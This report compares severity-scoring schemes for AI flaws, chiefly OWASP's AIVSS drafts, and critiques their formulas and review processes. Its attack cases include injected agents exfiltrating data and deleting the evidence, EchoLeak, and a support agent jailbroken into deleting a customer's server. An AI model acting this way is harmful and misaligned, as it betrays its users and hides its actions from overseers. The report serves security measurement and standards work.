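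The 70% test is easier to repeat than a judgement about capability gain, because a program can look for the same items every time. But finding those items doesn't establish whether the answer gives an attacker more than a textbook would, which is the main comparison in Anthropic's scale.

### Grading what an agent did

AIVSS estimates what could happen if someone exploited a flaw. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* instead uses a record of an agent's actions during an attack and grades the worst one from L0 to L6. At L0, the agent completes only the user's legitimate request or refuses the attacker's instruction. At L6, it takes a series of increasingly severe harmful steps, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record of sending it.

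A program calculates the grade from the agent's log. For each action, it checks in order whether the agent misused privileges, whether the effects went outside the task's proper scope, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The most severe action sets the grade for the whole run, and an escalating chain raises it to L6. OWASP's hijacked inbox example, which also ends with a deleted email, follows nearly the same pattern.

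Grading an agent by its worst action avoids adding unlike harms together, so ten trivial actions never add up to a catastrophe and ninety-nine harmless ones don't dilute a disaster. However, the grade doesn't reflect how many times the agent did something harmful. An agent that forwards one confidential email would get the same grade as one that forwards a thousand, if each email counted as the same kind of action.

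The researchers tried the scale on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which tool-using agents face prompt injection, and had a panel of AI models grade the same runs. The models mostly ranked severity as the program did, but they all tended to miss escalating chains, which rank highest on the scale. A team that replaced the program with AI judges could therefore underrate some of its worst results, and adding more judges wouldn't help much if they all missed the same cases.

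These grades need less guesswork than an AIVSS score because nobody has to decide how autonomous the agent is in principle. But they depend on what happens in each run. If an injected instruction works once in twenty attempts, nineteen runs may get L0 and one L6. The agent in a test may also have no access to payroll or live servers, so the test can't show what it would do with them. An owner could score the flaw with AIVSS, then run attacks to check whether the agent's behaviour supports the autonomy and tools scores.

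### The layers of CORTEX

*CORTEX*, proposed in August 2025, has the widest scope of these scales, covering AI system failures whether or not they result from an attack. It could, for example, compare the severity of a chatbot's invented answers with that of drift in a recommendation system, where performance changes as the data changes. Its classification, based on more than 1,200 real incidents, has seven domains, 29 groups of vulnerabilities and over 120 specific types of failure.

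They wanted to fill a gap between law and engineering. The EU AI Act assigns uses of AI to broad risk classes but doesn't rank the technical failures within a class. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what an organisation should do about risk without giving a way to calculate it. CORTEX is meant to turn both kinds of guidance into a number, which it builds in five layers:

1. A basic score combines likelihood with impact, using an exponential curve that reflects an aversion to risk.
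2. Adjustments for context and governance reflect where the organisation uses the system and which rules apply to it.
3. A technical score covers exposure to problems such as drift, poor traceability and deliberate attacks.
4. Further adjustments cover the conditions of deployment and the risk that remains after defences.
5. A statistical layer estimates how uncertain the result is and how bad the extreme cases could be.

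The curve in the basic score addresses a weakness of multiplying probability by impact. A 1% chance of a harm rated 100 and a 50% chance of a harm rated 2 both score 1.0, although most people would worry more about the rare disaster. A risk-averse curve can give the disaster more weight if it transforms the impact before the multiplication. If it transforms only the product, the two remain tied.

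The statistical layer uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from a plausible range. Two systems might both average 5 out of 10, but with nearly all of one's simulated scores between 4.5 and 5.5 and the other's ranging from 2 to 9. A single number wouldn't show this difference, and a hospital might reasonably give the more variable system priority. AIVSS has no equivalent, so an assessor who can't decide between 0.5 and 1 for a factor has to pick one, and the final score doesn't show the doubt. However, someone still has to choose the ranges for the simulation, and if the assessor has no evidence about how often a failure occurs, the results rest on a guess no matter how many times the calculation is repeated.

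CORTEX combines several adjustments that may overlap. If a hospital uses AI to diagnose patients, its sensitive setting could raise the context adjustment, its legal status could raise the governance adjustment, and its clinical use could raise the deployment adjustment. The risk of injuring patients would then count three times. AIVSS has a similar problem when an agent's reach raises both the CVSS score and the tools factor. CORTEX keeps each adjustment traceable, so a reader can look for duplicates. Organisations can also tune the weights, so two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same weights.

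Including governance in the score makes it useful to a compliance officer but less useful as a measure of harm. The same failure could score higher in a country with stricter rules, even though it hurts people no more there. That may be the right result for someone deciding which system an auditor will examine first, but it makes it harder for an engineer to tell which flaw could do the most damage.

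The 1,200 incidents are good evidence that the categories describe real failures, but they don't test the scores. Testing them would require scoring systems in advance and checking whether those with high scores later caused more harm.

### When the scales disagree

| Scale | What it rates | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS v0.8 | A flaw in a deployed agent | CVSS score, agent's abilities, threat, defences | 0 to 10 |
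| Frontier Model Forum | A jailbreak | Capabilities gained, scope, ease of deployment | A CVSS-style rating |
| Anthropic | A jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| 0DIN | A jailbreak on any subject | Models and vendors affected, range of subjects, danger of output | 0 to 10 |
| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | An agent's actions in one run | The agent's log | L0 to L6 |
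| *CORTEX* | A failure of an AI system | Likelihood, impact, context, rules, exposure | A composite score, with its uncertainty |

AIVSS and 0DIN both produce scores from 0 to 10, but an 8 on one has no relation to an 8 on the other. A security team that keeps all its findings in one list would have to record which scale each score came from, and shouldn't sort by score alone.

AIVSS can rate EchoLeak Critical, but Anthropic's scale would rate it CJS-0 at most, because Copilot gave the attacker a company's documents and no new skill in attacking computers. Anthropic designed the scale for a different problem, so the low level wouldn't mean that EchoLeak was harmless.

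AIVSS can also rate a jailbreak much lower than Anthropic's scale does, as with a chatbot that has no tools. Suppose a jailbreak gets the chatbot to find serious flaws in widely used software that no other tool can find. The chatbot leaks nothing, changes nothing and keeps running, so the CVSS score is 0. With a factor sum of 2.0 and the default constants, AIVSS gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 1.9, which is Low. Anthropic's scale could rate the same jailbreak Critical. A company that used only AIVSS would put it near the bottom of its list, even though the people who run the affected software would want to know about it immediately.

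Some cases fall within both scales, and these are the most likely to cause arguments. For example, a customer might persuade a hosting company's support agent to ignore its rule against touching other customers' machines and delete one of their servers. This is a jailbreak, since the customer bypassed a safeguard by prompting, and also a flaw in a deployed agent. If the CVSS score is 8.5 and the factor sum is 6.0, AIVSS gives 9.4 (Critical). An assessor could rate the same event CJS-0, because Anthropic's measure of capability gain is about expertise in cyberattacks and deleting a server takes one ordinary command. Another assessor might object that the customer had no way to delete those servers before, which is a gain over existing tools in the plain sense of the words.

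The hosting company should act on the AIVSS score, because it can immediately revoke the agent's permission to delete servers. The model's developer may have little to fix if the technique only persuades the model to break a rule that the hosting company wrote. If the technique also got the model to write new exploits, the developer would need to respond as well, and removing the agent's tools wouldn't stop the model from writing them.

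CORTEX can give a different result from all the other scales when there is no attacker. For example, a system that screens job applicants might drift until it rejects qualified people from one region. AIVSS and the jailbreak scales would have nothing to rate, because no one exploited a vulnerability or bypassed a safeguard, and no agent misused a tool. CORTEX could give the failure a high score because it affects many people in a use that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk.

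## How public and expert review is organised

AIVSS is still a draft, and OWASP relies on outside comments to correct it before version 1.0. Anyone may comment, volunteers revise the text, and a board of senior security specialists advises them. The project has attracted many comments, but outsiders can't easily tell what effect any one comment had.

### The long road to version 1.0

When OWASP released version 0.5 in July 2025, it planned to collect feedback and then publish the document as version 1.0 "in the near future". Huang reported that the work had already taken ten months and involved people in 15 countries. But the project's next release, in March 2026, was version 0.8, with a new formula. The extra draft suggests that the text needed more rewriting than the leaders expected. The new formula also needed its own review, because comments on the old one couldn't show whether it worked.

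AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* dates that further public review to 16 April 2026. VPN Central was still describing version 0.8 in June, and no newer draft had appeared by early December, about seven and a half months after the review began. The interval between versions 0.5 and 0.8 was equally long. The project had announced version 1.0 for 2026, so it has only a few weeks left to release it on schedule.

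After version 1.0, OWASP plans to reconsider the system every year or two, or sooner if agents change significantly. It asks AIVSS users to report where the rubric is unclear and to suggest new metrics or weights. The contribution rules in Huang's earlier repository, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, also invite case studies, comparisons with other frameworks and validation studies. Under those rules, anyone may submit a change with an explanation, and the maintainers then review it.

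### A thousand comments or 1,900

Version 0.8 states that it incorporates over 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. A summary of the project's press release gives a figure above 1,900. Both could be correct if the project received about 1,900 comments and used about 1,000 of them. The larger figure might also include comments from the project's own contributors, or count long comments as several. The lower figure is safer to cite because it comes from the document itself, but readers cannot check it because version 0.8 has no list of comments and replies.

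"Incorporates" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the authors made 1,000 changes to the text or that they took 1,000 comments into account.

Ecosyste.ms recorded 14 open issues in the public code repository in February 2026, a month before version 0.8 came out. The project may have closed many others, but most of the comments probably arrived some other way, such as in the margins of a shared document. Version 0.5 was nearly 100 pages long, so 1,000 comments would be about ten per page. Version 0.8 names about 120 key contributors, who would have made eight or nine comments each if they had written them all. At those rates, the comments look more like line-by-line editing than separate objections to the method.

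Some mistakes remained after this review. An appendix to version 0.8 refers readers to sections 4.1 to 4.8 for the scoring method, but the method is in section 3, and section 4 has only two subsections. The authors probably renumbered the sections without updating the reference. This error is harmless, but the mistake about user interaction in the goal manipulation example makes that flaw's CVSS score much too low. Even when a draft receives many comments, reviewers may not have recalculated its examples.

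The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, announced draft 0.0.8 of its definition of open-source AI on a public forum, with a list of changes. The list credits feedback from a legal review in Gothenburg and on the previous draft, and it records, for example, that "data transparency" had become "data information". Readers can see when the wording changed and object to it on the same forum. Changes to AIVSS are harder to follow because version 0.8 has a short summary of improvements that doesn't connect any of them to a comment.

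Publishing a reply to every comment would take volunteers about 83 hours per 1,000 comments, at five minutes each. OWASP could reduce this by grouping similar comments, fixing typographical errors without a reply, and explaining only the decisions that change scores, which are those on the formula, the factors and the categories.

### Who reviews and who decides

OWASP credits several overlapping groups:

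| Group | Size in version 0.8 | What it does, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Project leaders | 5 | Lead the project and write the document |
| Founding members | 51 | Made early design decisions and reviewed the work |
| Key contributors | About 120 | Draft, review, research, build tools and recruit others |
| Distinguished Review Board | 10 | Gives "strategic guidance and expert oversight" |

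The number of named contributors has grown from about 70 in version 0.5. The review board is new in version 0.8. Its members include two NIST employees, the heads of information security at Stanford and Harvard, a technology risk executive at TD Bank, the security chief of the hospital group Banner Health, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

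OWASP doesn't define "oversight". The board might approve every release, or it might only advise the leaders when asked. The document doesn't explain whether members vote, whether they can block a draft, or whether anyone publishes their advice. If a commenter argued that the tools factor should count double, several founding members disagreed, and the board was split, the leaders would presumably decide, since they write the text. A commenter who lost would have no stated way to appeal.

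The board also isn't fully independent of the people it oversees. Four of its ten members are founding members of the project, and two more are listed as key contributors. One of the project's leaders, Bhavya Gupta, was an information security officer at Stanford when version 0.5 came out, and Stanford's security chief now sits on the board. People who helped design a method understand the reasons for its design, so their advice is quicker and better informed. But they are also less likely to question its basic assumptions, such as adding the agent's factors to a CVSS score.

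Some people's affiliations differ from one listing to another. Martin Stanley appears as a NIST employee on the board and as "Independent" among the founding members, and David Webb is listed under CISA in one place and as independent in another. These differences suggest that people take part as individuals or have changed jobs. Either way, having two NIST employees on the board doesn't make AIVSS a NIST standard, nor does listing a bank executive show that the bank uses it.

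Two other OWASP projects similarly let the public comment freely while a smaller group controls the text. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) drew on more than 100 people for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and an expert review board then evaluated the list. The OWASP AI Exchange, an AI security guide whose project co-published AIVSS, takes questions from anyone on GitHub, but people must apply to become authors.

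### How FIRST reviewed CVSS v4.0

FIRST held a shorter review with a deadline, opening a public preview of CVSS v4.0 at its conference on 8 June 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CVSS Version Unveiled Amid Rising Cyber Threats* (2023), the plan was to take comments until 31 July (just under eight weeks), address them by the end of August and publish on 1 October. But Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* (2023) gives 30 September as the closing date, which makes the comment period about 16 weeks, and 1 November as the release date. FIRST may have extended the deadline, which would fit with the month's delay in publication.

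Red Hat, a member of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS, reports that the group worked on responding to each comment before the release. That is a stronger commitment than OWASP has made. It doesn't show how much the comments changed CVSS, though, because the group could respond to a comment without adopting it.

FIRST invited users to try the new version as well as read it. Kimbrell, in *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 public preview*, pointed them to a mock calculator and asked as many CVSS users as possible to respond. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* (2023) notes that FIRST hadn't yet released the actual calculation when the preview opened, so early reviewers could judge whether the questions about a flaw made sense but not whether a worse flaw got a higher score. The finished calculation was the largest visible addition between the preview's opening and the final release,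 but it isn't evidence that comments altered the standard, because FIRST had held it back at first.

AIVSS version 0.5 included its formula from the start, so anyone reviewing it could enter a few made-up flaws and check whether the ranking was sensible. This testing is easy and doesn't require access to a real agent.

Companies with a stake in the results also helped write CVSS. The Stack's *CVSS 4.0 aims for greater clarity on cybersecurity risk* (2023) names two CVSS authors, one from the network equipment maker Juniper Networks and one from the engineering firm Black & Veatch. Juniper and Red Hat both sell products that receive CVSS scores, and a supplier may prefer rules that make flaws in its products look less severe. A company that sells protection for AI agents could prefer rules that make flaws look more severe. Industry involvement is therefore normal in vulnerability scoring,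 but the likely direction of any bias depends on which kinds of companies take part.

### Formal procedures at NIST and ISO

NIST opens its drafts for comment for a fixed period. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for designing tests of AI systems, was open for 60 days, from 7 August to 6 October. NIST decides what goes into guidance documents like this one, without a vote by any outside body.

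The rules are stricter for Federal Information Processing Standards, which NIST develops and federal agencies must follow. NIST announces a proposed standard in the Federal Register and usually allows 30 to 90 days for comments. It then writes a public analysis of the comments, explaining which changes it made and why it rejected others. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision.

People outside NIST can also use the comments it receives. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents after asking the public for information. Because the filings were public, Wallsten and Lam (2026) could publish a guide to the recommendations in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Doing the same for the comments on AIVSS would require access to the project's records. The comment totals aren't comparable either, since one filing may contain a long argument with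 dozens of recommendations, while one comment on a shared document may only correct punctuation.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies. A committee of experts prepares a draft, and the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. If only participating members vote, the second condition is stricter, so a draft with 20 votes in favour and 10 against would meet the first condition but still fail.

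A national body that votes against an ISO draft must give technical reasons. On ISO's comment form, commenters identify the clause, mark each comment as general, technical or editorial, and propose a change. The committee records its response in the last column. A table like this would resolve most of the uncertainty about the AIVSS comment count, because readers could separate spelling corrections from objections to the formula.

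ISO's definition of consensus doesn't require unanimity, but no important group may have a sustained objection on a substantial issue, and the committee must try to reconcile conflicting arguments. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) requires accredited standards developers to balance the interests on their voting bodies. For most standards, no single interest category, such as producers or users, should have a majority. Developers must also answer objections in writing and provide a way to appeal.

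| Process | Time for comments | Who decides | What a commenter gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS v0.5 | About seven and a half months before the next draft | Apparently the project leaders | No published replies in v0.8 |
| CVSS v4.0 | 8 or 16 weeks, depending on the account | FIRST's CVSS group | A response to each comment, according to Red Hat |
| Federal Information Processing Standards | Usually 30 to 90 days | The Secretary of Commerce | A written analysis of the comments |
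| ISO drafts | 12 weeks | National standards bodies | A recorded response, which the committee can see |

Formal rules can slow review down. An ISO standard often takes about three years, and an AI agent may gain a memory, new tools and a new underlying model in that time. OWASP can publish a draft, learn that a factor doesn't work and replace it within months. ISO's comments and replies also usually circulate only among committee members, so the public sees less of the argument than it would in an open repository. Taking part can be expensive, which favours large companies.

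Informal work can also reach the formal process later. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* describes its aim as driving standards without setting one. In its roadmap, the community reviews the material before version 1.0, and the project then sends it to the groups working on the EU AI Act and on ISO/IEC 27090, a standard for AI security. The project says its guide has since shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, belongs to the relevant ISO and European working groups, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*, so the material had a direct route to them.

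AIVSS could take a similar path once its formula is stable. National bodies would then have to defend details that OWASP can now settle informally, such as why strong defences reduce a score by exactly a third. They would also want to see the reasons for earlier choices, which is another argument for recording comments now.

### What open review can add

Open review is useful for AIVSS mainly because no small group, including the project leaders, knows all the ways that people use agents. A bank employee might point out that an agent has different permissions for each customer, so it doesn't fit one level of the identity factor. A hospital might have an agent that works alone at night but needs approval during the day, so its level of autonomy changes.

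Outside users have already found that version 0.8 leaves open whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* settles this with stricter scoring rules. A reviewer could submit those rules as a proposed change with worked cases attached, which would be more useful than a general complaint that the rubric is vague.

Readers who aren't experts on agents can also check the arithmetic. With a spreadsheet, they can discover that the formula may rate a flaw with no impact as Medium. A closed committee might notice this too, but someone is more likely to notice it when more people try unusual inputs.

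Openness also gives a standard some legitimacy. Security teams use scores to set deadlines and justify delays, so they need other people to accept the numbers. A supplier that had the chance to object to a factor cannot as easily dismiss the resulting score as arbitrary. This benefit depends on commenters believing that somebody considered their objections. A supplier that sends a detailed criticism and hears nothing may trust the method less than if it had never been invited to comment.

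The licence for version 0.5 also lets anyone change the document and share the result, even commercially, if they credit the original and use the same licence. If OWASP rejected a better formula, its author could publish a modified version and let users choose. But competing versions would make scores harder to compare, so this option works best as a threat that encourages the leaders to listen to critics.

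### Who comments and who doesn't

AIVSS reviewers are unpaid volunteers, and people with a professional interest are more likely to take part. This can make representation uneven. On the list of key contributors, Qorvex Consulting has five people, as many as Google and Microsoft combined. Amazon has seven, and Lakera, which sells protection for AI applications, has four. These numbers reflect who volunteered, and nobody designed the group to represent the people who build, use or depend on agents. The numbers don't measure influence, since one person may have written a whole chapter and another a single sentence.

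Security vendors are also prominent among the project's founders and leaders. Adversa AI, Dreadnode, Lakera, Noma Security and Zenity all sell AI security products or services, and each had an employee among the founding members. Michael Bargury, one of the project's leaders, founded Zenity. Kayla Underkoffler, who leads another OWASP project that co-published AIVSS, works there.

Vendors are useful reviewers because they test many companies' agents and see attacks that a single owner might never encounter. But they may also gain from a method that rates more flaws Critical, because worried customers buy more protection. This doesn't show that any vendor pushed the formula in that direction, but version 0.8 does raise the score of nearly every flaw in an agent without proven defences. A published record of who argued for what would help the project answer anyone who suspected a commercial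 motive.

The review board brings in different interests. Universities, hospitals and banks have to act on the scores, so it burdens them if AIVSS labels too many flaws Critical. Only one board member, the founder of Contrast Security, is listed with a security vendor. But the board is advisory and has no defined vote, so it can balance the vendors' influence only if the leaders follow its advice.

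Hardly anyone in the lists represents the people an agent's failure would harm, and the affiliations include no obvious consumer group, trade union or patients' organisation. Those people's interests can differ from the owner's. In the draft decision tree for agents that CERT/CC hosts, damage limited to one user's data counts as "contained", the lowest level of impact. That may seem reasonable to a company with a million customers, but probably not to a patient whose psychiatric records an agent has emailed to an employer.

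A general invitation to comment on a long technical document is unlikely to reach patients. OWASP could instead give a patients' group three or four short cases, without CVSS vectors, and ask which harms the severity levels underrate. The answers could show where a business's idea of a small incident differs from other people's, though they wouldn't settle the formula.

### AIUC and the claim of neutrality

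OWASP co-published version 0.8 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for losses caused by AI agents. AIUC also created AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents, and auditors can certify companies that meet it. Huang called the co-publication a "landmark collaboration". The acknowledgements in version 0.8 list an AIUC employee, Emil Bender Lassen, for guidance "throughout development".

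Alongside version 0.8, OWASP released a crosswalk, a table that matches AIVSS to AIUC-1. A company that finds a tool misuse flaw could use it to look up the related requirements in AIUC-1. This saves work, especially for a company that already wants the AIUC-1 certificate. The crosswalk also directs users of OWASP's free method towards a standard that a commercial insurer created.

Insurers could be helpful partners because they have a strong reason to want accurate scores. They lose money if they underestimate the danger of an agent, and lose customers if they overestimate it and charge too much. Their claims records could also eventually show which flaws lead to expensive losses, which few other reviewers would know.

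But AIUC also benefits if AIUC-1 becomes the usual way to show that an agent is safe. If assessors began to accept an AIUC-1 certificate as proof of strong defences, the mitigation factor could lower a severe flaw's score by more than three points, even though the certificate might not show that the defences work against that flaw.

OWASP describes the project as "community-led, vendor-neutral security work". This is accurate in the sense that an assessor can calculate an AIVSS score without buying anything from AIUC or Zenity, and the formula doesn't favour any company's product. OWASP also maps the system to frameworks from NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, neither of which is tied to an insurance policy. Commercial ties are also common in OWASP's work on AI. The founder of its Top 10 for language-model applications is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and OWASP announced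 new sponsors for that list's parent project when it published the 2026 edition.

The neutrality of the process is harder to establish because version 0.8's acknowledgements don't state whether AIUC paid for any of the work, which parts its staff influenced, or whether they stayed out of decisions about the crosswalk. OWASP could address this by publishing contributors' financial interests, asking people to withdraw from decisions that affect their employers, and inviting the owners of competing standards to produce crosswalks on the same terms. It could also state in version 1.0 that no certificate counts as strong mitigation by itself.

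## What changed between the AIVSS drafts

OWASP has published three AIVSS formulas. The early draft's formula could only produce Low scores. Version 0.5 fixed that by averaging the CVSS score with the sum of the agent's ten factors, but the average was usually below the CVSS score. Version 0.8 adds to the CVSS score instead. It rates seven of OWASP's ten examples Critical, while version 0.5 rated none Critical.

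### The early formula

The early draft, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, covers AI systems in general and combines three components:

- AIVSS = (0.3 × base + 0.5 × AI-specific + 0.2 × impact) × temporal factor × mitigation multiplier

The base component multiplies five metric weights from CVSS version 3.1, such as 0.85 for an attack over a network. Impact is the average of four ratings for confidentiality, integrity, availability and harm to society. The temporal factor lowers the score slightly if, for example, an official fix exists. The mitigation multiplier runs from 1.0 for strong defences to 1.5 for weak ones.

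The AI-specific component carries half the weight. It multiplies nine ratings from 0 to 1, where higher is worse: model robustness, data sensitivity, ethical implications, decision criticality, adaptability, exposure to adversarial attacks, weaknesses over the system's lifecycle, governance, and threats to language models in the cloud. Model complexity can raise the product by up to 50%. Assessors consider 39 sub-categories, from the encryption of training data to the risk of discriminatory decisions.

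Multiplying the ratings makes bad systems look safe. The draft's rubric treats 0.7 as a severe weakness, but a system rated 0.7 on all nine metrics gets a product of 0.7⁹, or about 0.04. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a system with perfect governance would get 0 however weak its model or data.

The scale is also wrong. The draft gives scores a range of 0 to 10, but its components barely exceed 1. With the worst possible answer to every question, the weighted sum is about 1.27, and weak defences raise it to 1.9. The Low band extends to 3.9, so no flaw could be rated above Low. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because even putting all the weight on the AI-specific component gives a maximum of 2.25.

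The draft's example shows the problem by giving a score of 0.323 to a system with poorly protected sensitive data, a high risk of discrimination and little resistance to prompt injection. The correct product of the inputs is even lower, about 0.23. The example also halves the attack complexity weight to represent lower complexity, which lowers the score even though a simpler attack should raise it.

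In version 0.5, OWASP replaced the 39 sub-categories with ten factors with three levels each. This made scoring much quicker but narrowed what AIVSS covers. With the early draft, scorers could record that a system for screening job applicants rejects qualified people from one region, but versions 0.5 and 0.8 have no metric for discrimination or harm to society.

Descriptions of the drafts sometimes mix them up. TrustThink lists model robustness, ethical impact and decision criticality among the factors in version 0.5, although OWASP had already dropped them. Huang called version 0.5 the "initial release", but it was only the first version centred on agents.

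### Averaging the flaw with the agent

Version 0.5 has a much simpler formula:

- AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1.0 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 for one with a working exploit and 0.91 for one with no known exploit. OWASP gave the CVSS score and the factor sum equal weight because it considered the technical flaw and the agent around it equally important. It also favored an average because it is easy to understand and keeps the result between 0 and 10.

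The supply chain example, in which malicious code in an open-source library takes over the host computer, shows the problem with averaging. The vulnerability has a CVSS score of 9.3, but OWASP gave the agent a factor sum of only 1.0, so the result was (9.3 + 1.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 5.0, which is Medium.

OWASP defended this result by arguing that the attack was a traditional software exploit and the agent's abilities did little to amplify it. It wrote that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score". But if the agent's abilities add nothing to the harm, they should not change the score, because the attacker controls the whole host either way.

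The problem extended beyond supply chain flaws. With the default multiplier, the averaged score exceeds the CVSS score only if the factor sum is at least 6% higher than the CVSS score. Eight of OWASP's ten examples scored lower in AIVSS than in CVSS, one stayed the same after rounding, and only goal manipulation rose, from 2.1 to 3.0. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 could stay Critical only if the agent's factor sum was at least 9.5.

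An average could still be useful as a second number that shows how much a problem depends on the agent. A company that already patches by CVSS score would fix the library anyway, and could use the average to find problems its usual process misses. Version 0.5 also required assessors to report both components beside the score, so an analyst who saw a 5.0 could also see the 9.3 component. But OWASP told teams to fix the flaws with the highest AIVSS scores first. A team following this advice would deal with the deepfake extortion example, at 6.3, before a complete takeover of one of its own servers.

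### Sums that don't add up

Version 0.5 lists the ten factor scores behind each example, so readers can check the totals. Seven of the ten are wrong:

| Category | Printed sum | Correct sum | Printed AIVSS | Corrected AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 8.5 | 7.0 | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 (High) |
| Access control violation | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.6 (High) | 7.4 (High) |
| Cascading failures | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 (High) | 6.8 (Medium) |
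| Orchestration exploitation | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Identity impersonation | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 6.0 (Medium) |
| Memory manipulation | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 (Medium) | 5.5 (Medium) |
| Untraceability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 (Medium) | 4.5 (Medium) |

Of the ten examples, only critical-systems interaction (5.0), supply chain (1.0) and goal manipulation (4.0) have correct sums. Correcting the other seven doesn't change the order of the examples, but it moves cascading failures and orchestration exploitation from High to Medium.

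All seven errors make the total too high. If random slips were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all seven going upwards would be 1 in 128. More likely, someone changed the totals without changing the factor scores, or the reverse. In its introduction to the examples, OWASP describes the sums as "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking". Elsewhere in the document, it attributes them to threat modelling and expert judgement.

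The entry for supply chain risk also suggests late editing. The example and the final table give it a factor sum of 1.0 and a score of 5.0, but the chapter on interpreting results gives 2.0 and 5.5. Both pairs fit the formula, so the second is probably left over from an earlier version.

Adjusting scores to match a ranking is more serious than adding them up wrongly. Experts can reasonably check a new formula against a ranking and look for the reason if the two disagree. But once they have adjusted the inputs to fit the ranking, the agreement no longer supports the formula. The printed scores also didn't fully match OWASP's ranking. OWASP listed cascading failures above orchestration exploitation, and memory manipulation above critical-systems interaction, but the scores reversed both pairs.

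In version 0.8, the individual factor scores all add up to the stated sums. OWASP also gives a reason for every factor score, whereas version 0.5 had a short paragraph for each example. This lets readers challenge a particular score even if the total is right.

### The changes in version 0.8

| Feature | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the inputs | Average of CVSS and the factor sum | CVSS plus an uplift |
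| Meaning of AARS | The factor sum | The uplift |
| Effect of the threat multiplier | Changes the whole score | Changes only the uplift |
| Multiplier with no known exploit | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Allowance for defences | CVSS Environmental metrics | A separate mitigation factor |
| Replaced factor | Goal-driven planning | Natural-language interface |
| Reported result | Score and its two components | Score alone, with components optional |

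Before any allowance for defences, adding an uplift can't take the result below CVSS, which repairs the fault in the supply chain example.

OWASP kept the name AARS but changed its meaning between the two drafts. The AARS for tool misuse fell from 8.5 to 0.5, although the agent's factor sum rose from 8.5 to 9.0. Someone comparing only the AARS values might wrongly conclude that OWASP now considers the agent nearly harmless.

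Between versions 0.5 and 0.8, the multiplier for unreported exploits fell from 0.91 to 0.50, but the effect on a score depends on the flaw. In version 0.5, going from a working exploit to no known exploit would lower the tool misuse score from 8.7 to 8.1 and the goal manipulation score from 3.0 to 2.8. In version 0.8, the same step lowers the tool misuse score by 0.2 points and the goal manipulation score by 2.4.

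Version 0.5 had no mitigation factor. OWASP instead suggested replacing the CVSS Base score with one that accounts for local defences, such as a firewall that makes the attack harder. OWASP made two mistakes in this advice. It referred to a "Safety Requirement" metric, which CVSS v4.0 doesn't have, and it said that rating the need for confidentiality High would significantly increase the score. CVSS v4.0 already treats an unset requirement as High, so setting it to High would make no difference.

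The mitigation factor in version 0.8 resembles the multiplier in the early draft. In the early draft, having no effective defences raised the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.5, which increased the score by half. In version 0.8, strong defences lower the factor from 1.00 to 0.67, which reduces the score by a third. The ratio is the same, so the new factor may be the old one restated as a reduction. OWASP attributes the value of 0.67 only to a consensus among the designers.

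The goal-driven planning factor measured whether an agent could break a broad goal into steps. Its replacement measures whether requests in ordinary language directly control the agent's tools and plans. The new factor is more closely related to prompt injection, which works through language. But AIVSS no longer distinguishes an agent that looks up one fact at a time from one that plans a month-long project, unless another factor measures that difference.

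OWASP also changed what counts as self-modification. In version 0.5, an agent that could write to its own persistent memory scored 1 for this factor. In version 0.8, the top level requires an agent to change its tools or control flow, or to write and run code. An assistant that only saves notes about its users could therefore score as much as one point lower with the same abilities.

Finally, OWASP changed its account of what the ten factors describe. In the version 0.5 checklist, OWASP tells assessors to calculate one fixed sum for the agent, "independent of any specific vulnerability", and reuse it for all ten categories. But the worked examples have a different sum for each category. In version 0.8, OWASP calls the uplift vulnerability-specific, which fits the examples better.

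### Ten categories under two formulas

Both drafts score an example for each of the ten categories:

| Category | CVSS | AIVSS v0.5 | AIVSS v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.6 (High) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Orchestration exploitation | 8.3 in v0.5, 9.4 in v0.8 | 7.2 (High) | 10.0 (Critical) |
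| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 (Medium) | 8.9 (High) |
| Critical-systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.8 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 (Medium) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.8 (Medium) | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 (Low) | 7.1 (High) |

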